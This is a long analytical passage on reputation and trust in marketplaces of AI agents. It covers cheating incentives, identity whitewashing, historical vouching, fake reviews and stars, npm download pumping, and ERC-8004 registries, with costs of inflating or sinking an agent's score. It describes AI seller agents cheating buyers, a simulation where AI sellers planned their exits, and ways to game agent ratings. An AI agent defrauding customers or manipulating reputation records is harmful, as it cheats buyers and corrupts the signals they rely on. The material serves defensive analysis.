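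If buyers abandon any seller that cheats, cheating costs Northgate this $9. A one-time gain above $9, on top of the week's normal profit, makes it worth cheating and leaving. With a profit of *π* per period and a discount factor of *δ*, a seller stays honest as long as

one-time gain ≤ *δπ* / (1 − *δ*).

The limit is very sensitive to the discount factor:

| Discount factor | Value of future trade at $1 a week |
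|---|---|
| 0.5 | $1 |
| 0.8 | $4 |
| 0.9 | $9 |
| 0.99 | $99 |

In Cabral's basic version, the price is 1 and careful work costs *e*, so an honest seller earns 1 − *e* and a careless one saves *e*. The formula then gives *e* ≤ *δ*, so a seller with a *δ* of 0.9 works carefully unless careful work costs more than 90% of the price. An AI translator probably spends a few cents on careful work for a $5 label, so it has little reason to skimp.

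Cheating becomes a danger when a job is much larger than usual. If the tile company prepays Northgate $150 for a contract, Northgate can gain far more than $9 by keeping the money. Many small prepaid orders at once create the same incentive, so Bazaar counts sales in progress.

Cabral describes a borrower whose investments do well in some periods and badly in others. The borrower may have enough reason to repay on average but still default in a bad period, when repaying leaves little profit. The lender can prevent this by lending less in bad periods. Similarly, a buyer who can tell that a seller's trade is slow could prepay less.

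A known closing date is worse, because the seller has no reason to be honest in its last week. If buyers expect that and stay away, the seller has nothing to protect in the week before either, and the same reasoning removes the basis for trust in every earlier week. This matters because operators regularly retire agents. A later section describes a simulation in which AI sellers planned their exits. Keeping the closing date secret preserves trade but leaves the last customers unprotected. A deposit held for a few weeks after the agent closes would protect them better.

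Buyers also have to allow for honest mistakes. Suppose careful work costs 60% of what a correct translation is worth and still fails one time in ten, while careless work always fails. With a discount factor of 0.9, Cabral's model implies that buyers can keep the seller honest by boycotting it for four periods after each failure. A permanent boycott would also work, but it would cut the value of an honest seller's business by about 30%, because even honest sellers eventually fail.

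### Selling a good name

An operator that plans to leave has more reason to stay honest if it can sell its agent's name. Suppose Northgate's operator will close next week whatever happens, so future trade is worth nothing to it. If it can sell the name for $50 but cheating would make the name worthless, a fraud has to bring in more than $50 to be worthwhile. In a model by the economist Steven Tadelis, the possibility of a private sale kept sellers honest until they left.

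If names can be sold, bad sellers can buy good ones. Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name?*, treats a firm's name as its only asset and assumes that customers can't see when it changes hands. Firms then always trade names, and there is no equilibrium in which only good sellers buy the good ones. A bad seller with a good name can charge the higher prices it brings, at least until customers notice. In Tadelis (2001), *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information*, the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure, but better sellers still can't set themselves apart by buying better names.

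Filipovich (2000) doubts that trade in names helps buyers at all. In several models with imperfectly informed buyers, it didn't improve what they received and sometimes made it worse. These theoretical results rest on different assumptions, so they don't settle what would happen among AI agents. But the assumption that sales are invisible fits agents well, since an operator can hand over a key, or the company that owns it, without leaving a trace in the registry.

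Bryan's 90-day limit reduces the harm, because a swindler who buys a name can't use its inherited endorsements for longer than that. It also lowers the name's resale value, which gives a departing operator less reason to behave well. Limiting the harm is probably more important when a customer could lose $1,800 on one contract. An operator can instead lock a name so that nobody can transfer it, but under the current plans a name locked this way can't move to the next version of the naming system.

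### Starting again under a new name

Whitewashing means dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. It removes most of the penalty for cheating. If Northgate can come back next week as Eastgate, and buyers treat Eastgate like any established seller, then cheating costs Northgate only the price of a new identity instead of the $9 of future trade. When a new identity costs two cents, almost any fraud is profitable.

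Starting again has to cost at least $10 to deter a $9 fraud, because Northgate would pay that cost next week and values it today at 90% of its amount. Honest newcomers have to pay it too. Cabral notes that the cost can take many forms, including advertising that nobody needs to read, a period of low prices or a period of small loans.

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) worked out how much a whole community loses when its members can start again under new names. In their model, players meet in random pairs. Each earns 1 if both cooperate and nothing if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat earns 2 and the victim loses 1. A fixed share of players leaves after each period, and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see what each name has done.

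If players can't change names, punishing anyone who cheated in the last period is enough to deter cheating. But a cheat can escape punishment by returning as a newcomer when new names are free. The players could agree to stop cooperating forever if anyone ever cheats. This would deter cheating in theory, but a single mistake, such as an accidental keystroke, would end all cooperation.

The alternative is for newcomers to pay dues: they cooperate with established players, who sometimes cheat them. Suppose 10% of players leave in each period and established players collect dues in a fraction *r* of periods. An established player meets a newcomer one time in ten and earns 1 more than usual when collecting dues. A newcomer meets an established player nine times in ten and then gets −1 instead of 1. Their average earnings in a period are

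established player: 1 + 0.1*r*

newcomer: 1 − 1.8*r*

The difference is 1.9*r*. Cheating a cooperative partner gains 1 now, and the cheat has a 90% chance of still being there next period to suffer as a newcomer. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

0.9 × 1.9*r* ≥ 1, which means *r* ≥ 0.585.

Established players have to exploit newcomers in about 58% of periods, and a newcomer's expected earnings in its first period are slightly below zero. Average earnings across the community fall from 1 to 0.947. If *α* is the share of players who leave in each period, the average is

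1 − *α* / (2 − *α*).

With 20% leaving, the loss rises from 5% to 11%.

Friedman and Resnick proved that when the population is large and players occasionally make mistakes, no arrangement does noticeably better than one in which established players collect dues from newcomers. Established players must be sufficiently better off than newcomers, or they will cheat and start again. Transferring value from newcomers to established players is the least wasteful way to create that gap. Honest newcomers lose this value too, because nobody can tell them apart from returning cheats, but they recover some of it later by collecting dues themselves.

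In practice, dues are usually milder than being cheated. New sellers on eBay accepted lower prices, and in online trades of cards for the game Magic, the trader without a reputation had to send their card first. The theorem also suggests that a new translation agent should offer established buyers a discount instead of doing only tiny jobs, because lost work, unlike a discount, benefits nobody. The percentages apply only to the model, in which players can't choose their partners and nobody can fake a history.

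Buyers may distrust newcomers without agreeing among themselves to do so. In another of Cabral's models, each seller works for two periods. Suppose 1,000 new sellers arrive each period, of which half are good and succeed 90% of the time, and the rest are bad and succeed 50% of the time. Sellers that fail in their first period take new names. This adds 50 good sellers and 250 bad ones to the newcomers, so only 550 of 1,300 new names, or 42%, belong to good sellers. If a successful job is worth $100, buyers will pay a seller with a new name about $67, compared with $70 if nobody could change names.

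Stokkink, Stannat and Pouwelse (2020), in *Foundations of Peer-to-Peer Reputation*, require every reputation scale to have a lowest possible value, which is where newcomers start. If newcomers instead started at zero and a bad record could lower a score to −50, an agent at −50 would gain by starting again.

An entry fee can replace dues, but Friedman and Resnick show that a single fee doesn't suit everyone. In their example, 10% of players leave in each period, and poor players value money a hundred times as much as rich ones. The fee would have to be about 111 to stop a rich player from cheating and returning, but a poor player can expect to earn at most 10 in total, so the fee would keep all the poor players out.

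Their preferred solution is a free identifier that each person can get only once. A person disguises a new key by multiplying it by a random number, then asks a trusted intermediary to certify it. The intermediary checks who is asking and that they haven't asked before, then signs the disguised key. The signature remains valid after the person removes the disguise. The intermediary doesn't know which identifier belongs to the person, unless it can guess from the timing. Others can still use ordinary names, but buyers have good reason to distrust anyone who does.

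With such identifiers, newcomers no longer need to pay dues, because a known cheat can't pose as a newcomer. For AI agents, the identifier would have to belong to the principal. Such an identifier would also make losing a key much more serious. If the intermediary issues replacements, people can claim to have lost their keys whenever they have a bad record. If it refuses, an honest owner who loses a key has to trade under an ordinary name that buyers distrust.

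## What human and online reputation systems show

The models of cheating and leaving assume that future customers hear about a fraud and act on the news. Long before online markets existed, merchants and scholars had to find their own ways to make both happen.

### Merchants who reported on each other

In the eleventh century, the Maghribi traders, a group of Jewish merchants with roots in North Africa, did business across the Muslim Mediterranean. A merchant in Fustat, now part of Cairo, might ship pepper to an agent in Palermo. The merchant couldn't see what the pepper sold for, so the agent could misreport the price or keep the goods. Historians know about these dealings from hundreds of the traders' letters, which survived in a Fustat synagogue's store of old papers that might contain God's name.

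In *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, the economist Avner Greif (1993) attributes the agents' honesty to the threat of a boycott. He describes a "coalition" of traders who shared news about agents, so an agent who cheated one member could expect no work from the others.

In Greif's model, a merchant who lost nothing to a fraud still has reason to turn away the capable agent who committed it, because an agent whom other merchants shun has less to lose by cheating. The model assumes that all agents are equally inclined to cheat, so merchants learn nothing about an agent's character from an old fraud. Suppose an agent earns $1 a week, a dollar next week is worth 95 cents today, and each job has a 10% chance of ending every week for reasons nobody controls. An agent in good standing finds a new merchant at once, so future trade is worth 0.95 / 0.05 = $19. A shunned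 agent has only the present job, so its discount factor is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 and its future trade is worth 0.855 / 0.145, or about $5.90. The shunned agent would cheat for a gain of $6, so a merchant does better to hire someone else, and the boycott needs no enforcement as long as everyone expects it.

Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, defends this account with cases from the letters. After people accused Abūn ben Sadaqa of embezzling a trader's money, he complained that a correspondent was ashamed to receive his letters. He cleared his name but still struggled to find partners. When a merchant accused Yaḥyā ben Mūsā of withholding the proceeds of a sale, people who owed Yaḥyā money held it back. A community leader consoled Yaḥyā by saying that the accuser had made false claims before and that people remembered such things. The traders evidently kept track of accusers as well. About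 15% of the letters' content concerns other traders' conduct.

The withheld debts gave the boycott much of its force. Greif found that 71% of the Maghribi traders who appear repeatedly in the records worked as both merchants and agents, compared with 21% in Genoa. An agent who was also a merchant had his own goods and money in other traders' hands, and these served as a kind of deposit against cheating.

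Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, reject the claim that the traders formed a coalition. They find no case that shows one existed, and they argue that the traders relied on both reputation and the courts. Some traders formed a network of trusted associates, but it had no clear membership and didn't exclude outsiders.

Greif replies that the sources his critics cite contain at most four court disputes between Maghribi merchants and their agents, although two leading merchants alone had more than 550 associates. But he accepts that counting lawsuits is a poor test, because a court that works well deters cheating. The surviving papers therefore can't show how the traders would have behaved without courts. Both sides agree that a trader with a bad name lost business, though people often draw a stronger lesson from the case.

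AI agents could exchange reports on each other far faster than ships carried letters. Deposits would be harder to copy, because an agent that collects its fee on delivery leaves nothing for other agents to withhold.

### Chains of narrators

A hadith is a report of something the Prophet Muhammad said or did, and it comes with an *isnad*, the chain of people who passed it on. Hadith scholars had to judge these narrators, many of them long dead, and compiled biographical dictionaries that graded thousands of them.

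The thirteenth-century scholar Ibn al-Salah set out what became the standard definition of a sound report. The chain of narrators must have no gaps, and every narrator must be both upright and accurate. The report must not contradict more reliable ones or have a hidden defect. Honesty and accuracy were separate tests, so a pious man with a poor memory failed. To check accuracy, critics compared what several students of the same teacher had passed on and gave a lower grade to anyone who often disagreed with the rest. None of the path-checking systems for AI agents described earlier grades endorsers this way.

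Scholars also disagreed about what counted as a link. Al-Bukhari, whose ninth-century collection is the most respected, looked for evidence that each narrator had met the next. Muslim ibn al-Hajjaj, his younger contemporary, generally accepted a link if the two narrators had lived at the same time and could have met.

Hadith critics sometimes graded a narrator's reports by when students had heard them. They judged that 'Ata' ibn al-Sa'ib, an eighth-century narrator, had become confused in old age, so they accepted reports from his early students and doubted those from later ones. A registry could make the same distinction among an agent's endorsements by recording which software version issued each one.

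The weak point was that anyone could invent a report and attach a chain of respected names. In 1950 the historian Joseph Schacht argued that many chains were later inventions, extended backwards to reach greater authorities. Harald Motzki and others have since dated some reports earlier than Schacht allowed. Digital signatures would largely prevent this kind of forgery, but they would not replace the critics, who spent generations comparing texts to learn who reported accurately.

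### What a good name earned on eBay

eBay gave researchers a chance to measure reputation by experiment. Paul Resnick, Richard Zeckhauser and colleagues worked with an established seller of vintage postcards who had about 2,000 favourable ratings. The seller offered matched batches of cards, one under the usual name and the other under a new one. The same person packed and posted both, so the main difference a buyer could see was the record. The 2006 paper, *The Value of Reputation on eBay*, reports that buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more for cards from the established name.

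That is a real premium, but a small one to set against theft. Suppose a seller makes one sale a week, steals one payment and returns under a new name that never catches up. It loses 8.1% of the price on every later sale. With the discount factor of 0.9 used earlier, this loss is worth

0.9 × 0.081 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.73

of one sale. Stealing a single payment brings in more. With a factor of 0.99, the loss rises to about eight sales, so only a patient seller would be deterred by the premium alone. eBay's sellers also had to reckon with payment reversals, the law and their own consciences.

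In a smaller experiment, the researchers gave some of the new names one or two bad ratings. Buyers paid these sellers no less than the new sellers without bad ratings. People may have overlooked the ratings or already expected little of a newcomer. A purchasing agent would probably read every rating, and if it applies a strict threshold like the tile company's 90%, a seller with a weak record could lose the whole job rather than an 8% premium. We can therefore learn little about agent markets from the exact premium.

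### Retaliation and rating inflation

eBay originally let buyers and sellers rate each other in public, one after the other. In an earlier study, Resnick and Zeckhauser found that about 99% of buyers' ratings were positive. They also found that the two sides' ratings were strongly correlated, which suggested that people returned praise for praise and complaint for complaint. A buyer who criticised a seller risked a bad rating in return, and many kept quiet. Chrysanthos Dellarocas and Charles Wood used the pattern of silences in auctions of rare coins to estimate how buyers really felt, and put the satisfied share at about 79%.

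The number of customers who leave no rating can be useful information about a seller. Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis divided each eBay seller's positive ratings by its total sales instead of by its total ratings. The typical seller had a perfect conventional score, but only about two thirds of its sales had received a positive rating. Buyers who bought from a seller with a low share were less likely to return to eBay. An agent registry could calculate the same share if it recorded every job. Where the seller decides which endorsements to show, as in the W3C scheme, nobody else knows how many customers left none.

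In May 2008 eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings. Tobias Klein, Christian Lambertz and Konrad Stahl found that buyers' satisfaction then rose, but sellers didn't leave the site any faster. This suggests that the improvement came from existing sellers trying harder rather than bad sellers leaving. A one-sided system exposes sellers to unfair complaints, which eBay had to deal with itself.

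Airbnb hosts and guests need to know about each other, so both write reviews, and each side's review stays hidden until both sides have submitted one or the deadline passes. In an experiment that Andrey Fradkin, Elena Grewal and David Holtz analysed, this reduced retaliation and brought in more reviews. Average ratings fell only slightly, so fear of retaliation was evidently just one reason they were high.

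Agents could rate each other blind without a company in the middle. Each would first publish

Hash(rating, random number),

and reveal the rating and the number only after the other had published its own hash. The random number stops anyone from guessing the rating by trying all five stars. An agent could still refuse to reveal a rating after seeing the other's, so the rules would need a deadline and a penalty.

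Ratings can also drift upwards without any threat. In *Reputation Inflation*, Apostolos Filippas, John Horton and Joseph Golden studied a large online market for freelance work. In 2007 about a third of its ratings were perfect, and by 2016 more than four fifths were. Employers' private feedback to the platform didn't improve as much, so better work can't explain the rise. The researchers argue that employers don't want to harm a worker. Once most ratings are perfect, four stars looks like a complaint, so even a mildly disappointed employer gives five.

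When the platform began showing future employers an aggregate of workers' private scores, those scores began to inflate too. Keeping raters anonymous did not prevent inflation once their ratings could hurt a worker. A marketplace for agents might instead ask raters for comparisons, such as which of two translators did better, because a rater cannot rank every seller first.

### Buying reviews, stars and downloads

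Real purchases can support fake reviews. Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio joined private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers, and followed roughly 1,500 of the products on offer. Reviewers bought a product through Amazon, left five stars and got their money back, sometimes with a small commission. Amazon marked the reviews as verified purchases, but the refunds went through a channel that shoppers couldn't see. Colluding agents could send each other similar secret refunds.

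Ratings and sales rose while a seller was recruiting reviewers. When the recruiting stopped, the average rating fell and the share of one-star reviews increased, a sign that many buyers had been misled. Amazon removed many of the reviews, but typically only after more than three months, when the seller had already made its sales.

Requiring a purchase still helps deter fake reviews. Expedia accepted hotel reviews only from people who had booked through it, so a hotel that wanted to attack its neighbour there had to pay for a room at the neighbour's each time. TripAdvisor let anyone write a review. Dina Mayzlin, Yaniv Dover and Judith Chevalier compared the same hotels on both sites and found that those with a competitor next door had relatively more bad reviews on TripAdvisor, which is consistent with rivals writing some of them.

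Stars on GitHub, the largest site for sharing software code, cost less to fake because starring a project requires only an account. Developers use the count to choose software, and investors use it to judge start-ups. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) describes merchants who sell stars in batches of 50 or 100, groups whose members star each other's projects, and companies that give gifts in exchange for stars.

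Their program looks for two signs of fake stars. One is an account that stars a single project and does almost nothing else. The other is "lockstep", in which a group of accounts stars the same group of projects within short periods. For example, three accounts might fit the pattern if at least two of them starred each of three projects within 30 days. The program then keeps only projects with at least 50 suspicious stars, the usual minimum order when buying stars.

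Between July 2019 and December 2024, it flagged 6.0 million stars and 18,617 projects with fake-star campaigns. The flagged stars were under 2% of all stars on GitHub, but most promoted short-lived projects that carried malware. One such project had 111 stars, at least 109 of them suspicious, and its code stole cryptocurrency. For projects that wanted real users, the stars attracted attention for less than two months and then became a liability.

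The program caught 81% of the projects in a malware campaign that researchers had already confirmed. It works partly because star merchants promise quick delivery, which forces their accounts to act together. An operator that creates its own fake endorsers has no such deadline and could spread their endorsements over a year. Fake accounts also star popular, innocent projects to look normal, so a registry that punished every project they endorsed would punish innocent ones too.

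Faking downloads doesn't require fake accounts. npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages, counts a download every time its servers send out a package file. npm's *numeric precision matters* explains that the count includes downloads by automated build servers, mirrors and robots that analyse every package. McCarty (2025), in *Russian hackers manipulate npm to make realistic packages*, found ten malicious packages with apparent downloads in the millions.

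In 2026 the makers of a package called "ambar-src" used automated downloads to inflate its download count. According to Tenable's *Download pumping*, they first uploaded 428 harmless versions in two hours, and mirrors and scanners fetched each one. Three days later, when the package had more than 30,000 downloads and a long history of updates, they added malicious code. By the end it had 724 versions and about 50,000 downloads.

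The security company Tenable repeated the trick with three test packages:

| What changed in each version | Automatic downloads per version |
|---|---|
| Only the version number | 136 |
| The version number, with an unchanging script that runs on installation | 142 |
| The version number and the installation script | 158 |

Attackers often hide malware in such scripts, so Tenable had expected security scanners to inspect them more often. If that explains the difference, these inspections made suspicious-looking packages appear more popular. A count of how often other agents contact a seller could mislead in the same way, because an auditor's visit would add as much as a customer's.

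ReversingLabs quotes Jacob Krell, a security specialist, who warns that AI coding tools recommend packages by popularity. An inflated download count would then lead the tools to recommend a package, and those recommendations would lead to real downloads. Tenable advises waiting three or four days before installing any new package or version, because security companies usually find malware by then. The wait has to apply to each version, since the harmful code in "ambar-src" arrived after the package was already three days old. Waiting would help less against an agent that takes payment for a contract and disappears the same day.

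### Laws against fake reviews

In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission rule that took effect in October 2024 bans fake reviews, including AI-generated ones, and paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative. It also bans buying and selling fake followers and views when the buyer uses them to misrepresent its influence for business. In 2025 the maximum penalty was $53,088 per violation. The European Union has banned fake consumer reviews since May 2022 and requires traders to say whether and how they check that reviewers bought the product. Britain introduced its own ban in April 2025, with fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. Platforms there that publish reviews must also take reasonable steps to keep out fakes.

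By the earlier formula for stakes, a penalty of $53,088 would deter a false review worth $100 if the chance of having to pay were one in 530. The difficulty is reaching the offender. In December 2025 the Commission sent warning letters to ten companies under its new rule, and the British authority had by then obtained promises from Google and Amazon to act against businesses that buy reviews. A regulator can find these companies' names, offices and money, but could not easily find those of a pseudonymous operator behind 412 copied agents, so pressure on the platform is more likely to work.

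These rules are also about consumers, so it is unclear how far they would cover an endorsement that one company's agent gives to another company's agent. General laws against fraud still apply.

### Vouch lists in open-source software

Open-source projects publish their code and let outsiders propose changes, called pull requests. Writing one used to take enough effort to discourage most people who didn't understand the code. AI tools can now produce a plausible one in seconds, but a maintainer still has to read it. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* reports that developers merge more than 90 million pull requests each month, up from 25 million in January 2023.

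One response is *Vouch*, by the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, which was new when Willison (2026) wrote about it in early February 2026. Hashimoto's terminal program Ghostty uses it. Maintainers keep a text file of usernames, and the software can automatically close pull requests from anyone who isn't on the list. A minus sign before a name denounces that person, and the maintainer can add a reason. A project can also admit everyone except those it has denounced, or accept the decisions in other projects' lists.

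An entry contains much less information than Calder's endorsement of Tarn. It has no scope, no expiry date and no named endorser, although a project's change history may show who added it and when. A maintainer who vouches for the wrong person forfeits nothing. GitHub lets someone else claim a username after its holder gives it up, so an old entry could admit a stranger.

GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* traces Vouch back to Advogato. In *Vouch*, a forum discussion opened by chwtutha, alexjurkiewicz objected that the web of trust had already failed for PGP. In this view, a list for one organisation is fine, but a network of shared lists is only as strict as its laxest member. Few people want to vet newcomers, and lists go out of date. The objection is persuasive for shared lists, but less so within a single project, where the maintainers have usually read the person's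 code and so have the first-hand experience that Jøsang requires for a referral.

rosslazer, in *Show HN*, went a step further with an index that collects vouch lists from across GitHub and gives each person a score. A vouch from a project with many stars counts for more, and rosslazer planned to let the score approve contributors automatically. Anyone who can buy stars could then create a project, buy it a few hundred and list their own fake accounts as vouched.

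Sharing denouncements may do more harm than sharing vouches. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) examined pull requests that maintainers had marked as worthless AI output. Maintainers closed most of them without comment or review, and marked some only because they looked AI-made. If a maintainer denounced an honest newcomer for that reason and other projects copied the denouncement, the newcomer could lose access to all of them without learning why.

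Other projects have adopted stricter or milder limits. codenote's *From Policy Documents to Closing the Gate* reports that the web browser Ladybird closed every route for outside changes, while OpenAI's coding tool Codex accepts them only by invitation. GitHub's *Limit open pull requests for users without write access* (2026) introduced a feature that, since June 2026, has let maintainers cap how many pull requests an outsider can have open at once and put trusted people on a bypass list. Maintainers of Homebrew and AutoGPT praised the feature in comments that GitHub selected for publication. In October, GitHub added automatic exemptions for accounts above a certain age or with enough accepted changes in the same project. Account age is weak evidence because an operator can register a hundred accounts and wait, but accepted changes are better evidence because a maintainer had to approve each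 one.

*Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) argues that all these measures reduce the number of bad contributions but don't solve the problem of trust. The worst attacks came through accounts that people already trusted, and a vouch list would have admitted them. In one, a contributor called Jia Tan spent more than two years doing useful work on xz, a compression tool, while other accounts, probably fake, pressed its tired maintainer to share control. Jia Tan was given control and in 2024 released versions with a hidden backdoor, which an engineer found only because logins had become about half a second slower. In another, a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm by stealing the credentials of established developers.

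Chiang would rather see more people reviewing code and tighter control over what each account may do. The experience of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, supports this. Its maintainers look at a pull request only after it passes all 200 automated tests, and AI-written pull requests haven't been a problem for them. Security reports have no such filter. The share that proved genuine fell from over 15% to below 5% in 2025, and curl stopped paying for them in January 2026. Agents that buy work a computer can check may therefore need less vouching than those that buy translations.

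### What agents have and lack

People's vouching worked best under conditions that AI agents share only in part:

| Condition | How it helped people | Do AI agents have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated dealings | Maghribi merchants could stop hiring a cheat | Often, but an operator can retire an agent at any time |
| News about conduct | Traders wrote to each other about agents and accusers | Yes, and forged news travels just as fast |
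| Costly identities | A trader couldn't easily swap family and home town | No, unless a registry charges for them or checks principals |
| Legal recourse | Courts could settle debts and estates | Only where the principal is known and the loss is worth a lawsuit |
| Competent endorsers | Hadith critics compared texts, and maintainers read code | Sometimes, but few systems check |

Costly identities matter most, because repeated dealings and courts do little to restrain an agent that can return under a new name.

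Legal recourse is hardest to provide for small purchases. A swindler who takes one cent from each of a million buyers collects $10,000, but no buyer loses enough to make complaining or suing worthwhile. A marketplace or payment company could bring a single claim for all of them if it had kept the records and knew whom to sue.

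## What happened in open registries of AI agents

ERC-8004 is an Ethereum standard for public registries where anyone can list an AI agent or review one. No marketplace checks who is behind an account or refunds a cheated buyer. People from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase proposed the standard in August 2025, according to *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026). The first registries opened on Ethereum in January 2026, and by September the standard was running on more than twenty blockchains.

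It defines three registries:

- The *Identity Registry* gives each agent a number and a link to a registration file, which describes the agent and lists where to reach it. The number is a token that the owner can sell, and the agent's feedback goes with it.
- The *Reputation Registry* stores feedback from clients.
- The *Validation Registry* is for independent checks. An agent asks a named validator to check a piece of work, for example by doing the job again, and the validator replies with a score from 0 to 100.

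Only the first two registries are in use. Singh reports that the developers withdrew the Validation Registry to rework it with specialists in trusted execution environments, so buyers have to rely on what clients say.

Suppose Calder reviews Tarn's translation. Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026) lists the fields of a feedback record:

| Field | In Calder's feedback |
|---|---|
| Agent | Tarn's number in the Identity Registry |
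| Client | Calder's blockchain account |
| Value and decimals | 9500 with two decimals, which means 95.00 |
| Tags | "quality" and, optionally, a second label |
| Endpoint | The web address of the service that Calder used |
| Evidence (optional) | A link to a longer report, and the report's hash |

The registry takes the client's account from the transaction, so nobody can post feedback as Calder without Calder's key. Calder can revoke the feedback, but the revoked record stays public. Nothing in the record shows who Calder's principal is, and the registry doesn't check the evidence.

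Its only rule against self-rating bars an agent's owner, and any account the owner has authorised to manage the agent, from reviewing that agent. Northgate's operator can get round this by opening another account.

Earlier drafts of *ERC-8004* were stricter than the deployed version. The draft by De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) required every reviewer to register and the seller to authorise the buyer's feedback when it accepted the job. A later draft on Ethereum's standards site let unregistered clients leave feedback, but it kept the authorisation requirement and set a rating scale from 0 to 100. The deployed version has neither the authorisation requirement nor the scale.

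Authorisation would have stopped a rival from complaining about a job that never took place. It wouldn't have stopped Northgate from authorising its own fake feedback, as the later draft says. A seller could also have withheld authorisation from a customer who seemed likely to complain. Dropping the requirement made both honest and malicious criticism easier.

### Many registrations, few agents

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, by Xihan Xiong and colleagues, is the largest study of these registries so far. It first appeared in June 2026 and covers every registration and feedback record on Ethereum and two cheaper blockchains, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base, up to 13 May 2026, a total of 173,473 registrations and 155,300 feedback records.

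| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No link to a registration file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid file that declares a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Agents with feedback | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |

Only about 12,000 of the registered agents listed a service address in the proper format. The paper's abstract calls these services "live", but the count is based on addresses declared in registration files, and some of those probably didn't work.

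Many agents were registered in bulk or with identical descriptions. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created 15,607 agents, nearly half the total. Another 49,187 agents, almost all on BSC, had the same description, "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation". Bulk registration isn't necessarily suspicious, since a platform may do it for its users. An account associated with one platform, Nookplot, received 6,975 agent tokens on Base and transferred all but 66 of them, each to a different account.

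The registries have grown a lot since May. *AgentValve* cites a count of more than 550,000 registered identities by October 2026. But registration counts are a poor measure of use. OB-David's separate study of Ethereum up to 9 June, *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, found that about 95% of agents had no feedback from any client. Only 35 agents had feedback from more than four clients, so Tarn, with six endorsers, would have been among the most widely reviewed agents on the chain.

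OB-David also found that registered agents rarely reviewed each other. Most feedback came from ordinary accounts, which could belong to people or to unregistered agents. Mafrur and Khusumanegara also studied Ethereum and reached a similar conclusion in *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy* (2026), calling adoption "registration-heavy but operationally shallow".

Someone replying to OB-David suggested that agents may do much of their work and judge each other without recording it on Ethereum. That is a fair objection to measuring the market's size from the registry, but it doesn't help a buyer, who can't see the unrecorded work.

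### Scores that don't measure the same thing

The value in a feedback record can be almost any number, and reviewers choose their own tags. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* gives examples such as an uptime of 99.77%, a response time of 560 milliseconds and revenues of $560. If an agent had three records, with that uptime, that response time and a quality score of 90, the average of their values would be about 250. A slower response time of five seconds would raise the average to about 1,730.

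Reading one tag at a time avoids this, but only if everybody uses the tag the same way. Xiong and colleagues found 19 records on Ethereum with the tag "review". Their values ran from 3 to 100 with a median of 4, so some reviewers were apparently scoring out of five and others out of 100. A buyer therefore can't tell whether a 4 is a good score or a bad one.

A buyer also usually cannot tell whether the reviewer ever used the agent, because hardly any feedback includes a payment reference or a task identifier, and none on BSC does. Since reviewers might have paid without mentioning it, Xiong and colleagues also searched Base for payments in the format x402 uses. Only 6.2% of reviewers had made such a payment to anyone, and those reviewers wrote 5.1% of the feedback.

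Xiong and colleagues call this test conservative because it gives a reviewer credit for paying any seller at all. But it misses customers who used a free service, paid in another currency or paid from a different account. Those customers could have attached a task identifier, though hardly anyone did.

### What it costs to change a score

The registry's own summary is a plain average of the selected records, with no useful limit on their values. One record can therefore move it anywhere. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, a single new rating of

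(*n* + 1)*τ* − *nm*

brings the average to any target *τ*. The agent with the most feedback had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero.

Suppose a buyer's software counts only ratings between 0 and 100. An attacker then needs several top ratings instead of one enormous one. After *k* ratings of 100, the average is

(*nm* + 100*k*) / (*n* + *k*).

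For this to reach *τ*, the attacker needs

*k* ≥ *n*(*τ* − *m*) / (100 − *τ*),

rounded up to a whole number. An agent with eight ratings averaging 80 needs 8 × 10 / 10 = 8 more to reach 90.

Honest ratings make this more expensive, but most agents had very few. Xiong and colleagues found that the median agent on each chain needed only one top rating to reach 90, and that between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer. The median transaction fee for one feedback record was:

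| Chain | One record | Eight records |
|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | $0.055 | $0.44 |
| BSC | $0.0042 | $0.034 |
| Base | $0.0027 | $0.022 |

These prices leave out the small cost of opening and funding an account. But an attacker may need only one account, because the registry lets the same client review an agent repeatedly. One reviewer on Base gave the same agent 1,181 records.

Damaging a rival can take even less effort. If an agent has eight ratings averaging 95, a single zero lowers its average to 84. A buyer that requires a score of 90 would then reject the agent.

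Xiong and colleagues estimated the value at stake by adding up the x402 payments that agents on Base had received, counting only payments they could trace to a single agent. Among agents with at least one such payment, the median total received was $0.70 and the mean was $16.74. The median is 259 times the price of one feedback record.

That ratio compares the cost of an attack with an agent's past income, not with what the attacker would gain. A better score might bring no new customers, and the study didn't examine whether any buyer had lost money because of a false score. Still, at a quarter of a cent per record, one extra sale at the typical x402 price of one cent could cover the cost of an attack on Base.

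### Grouping reviewers by their first funder

A new blockchain account is empty, so it usually can't pay for its first transaction until someone sends it currency. Xiong and colleagues looked up who had made that first payment to each reviewer and grouped the reviewers accordingly. If one account had first funded forty of Northgate's endorsers, all forty would be in one group. If one of those forty had then funded ten more, those ten would join the same group. The researchers also joined groups on different chains when the same address had funded both.

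They flagged every reviewer who shared a funder in this way, removed the flagged feedback and recalculated the scores:

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
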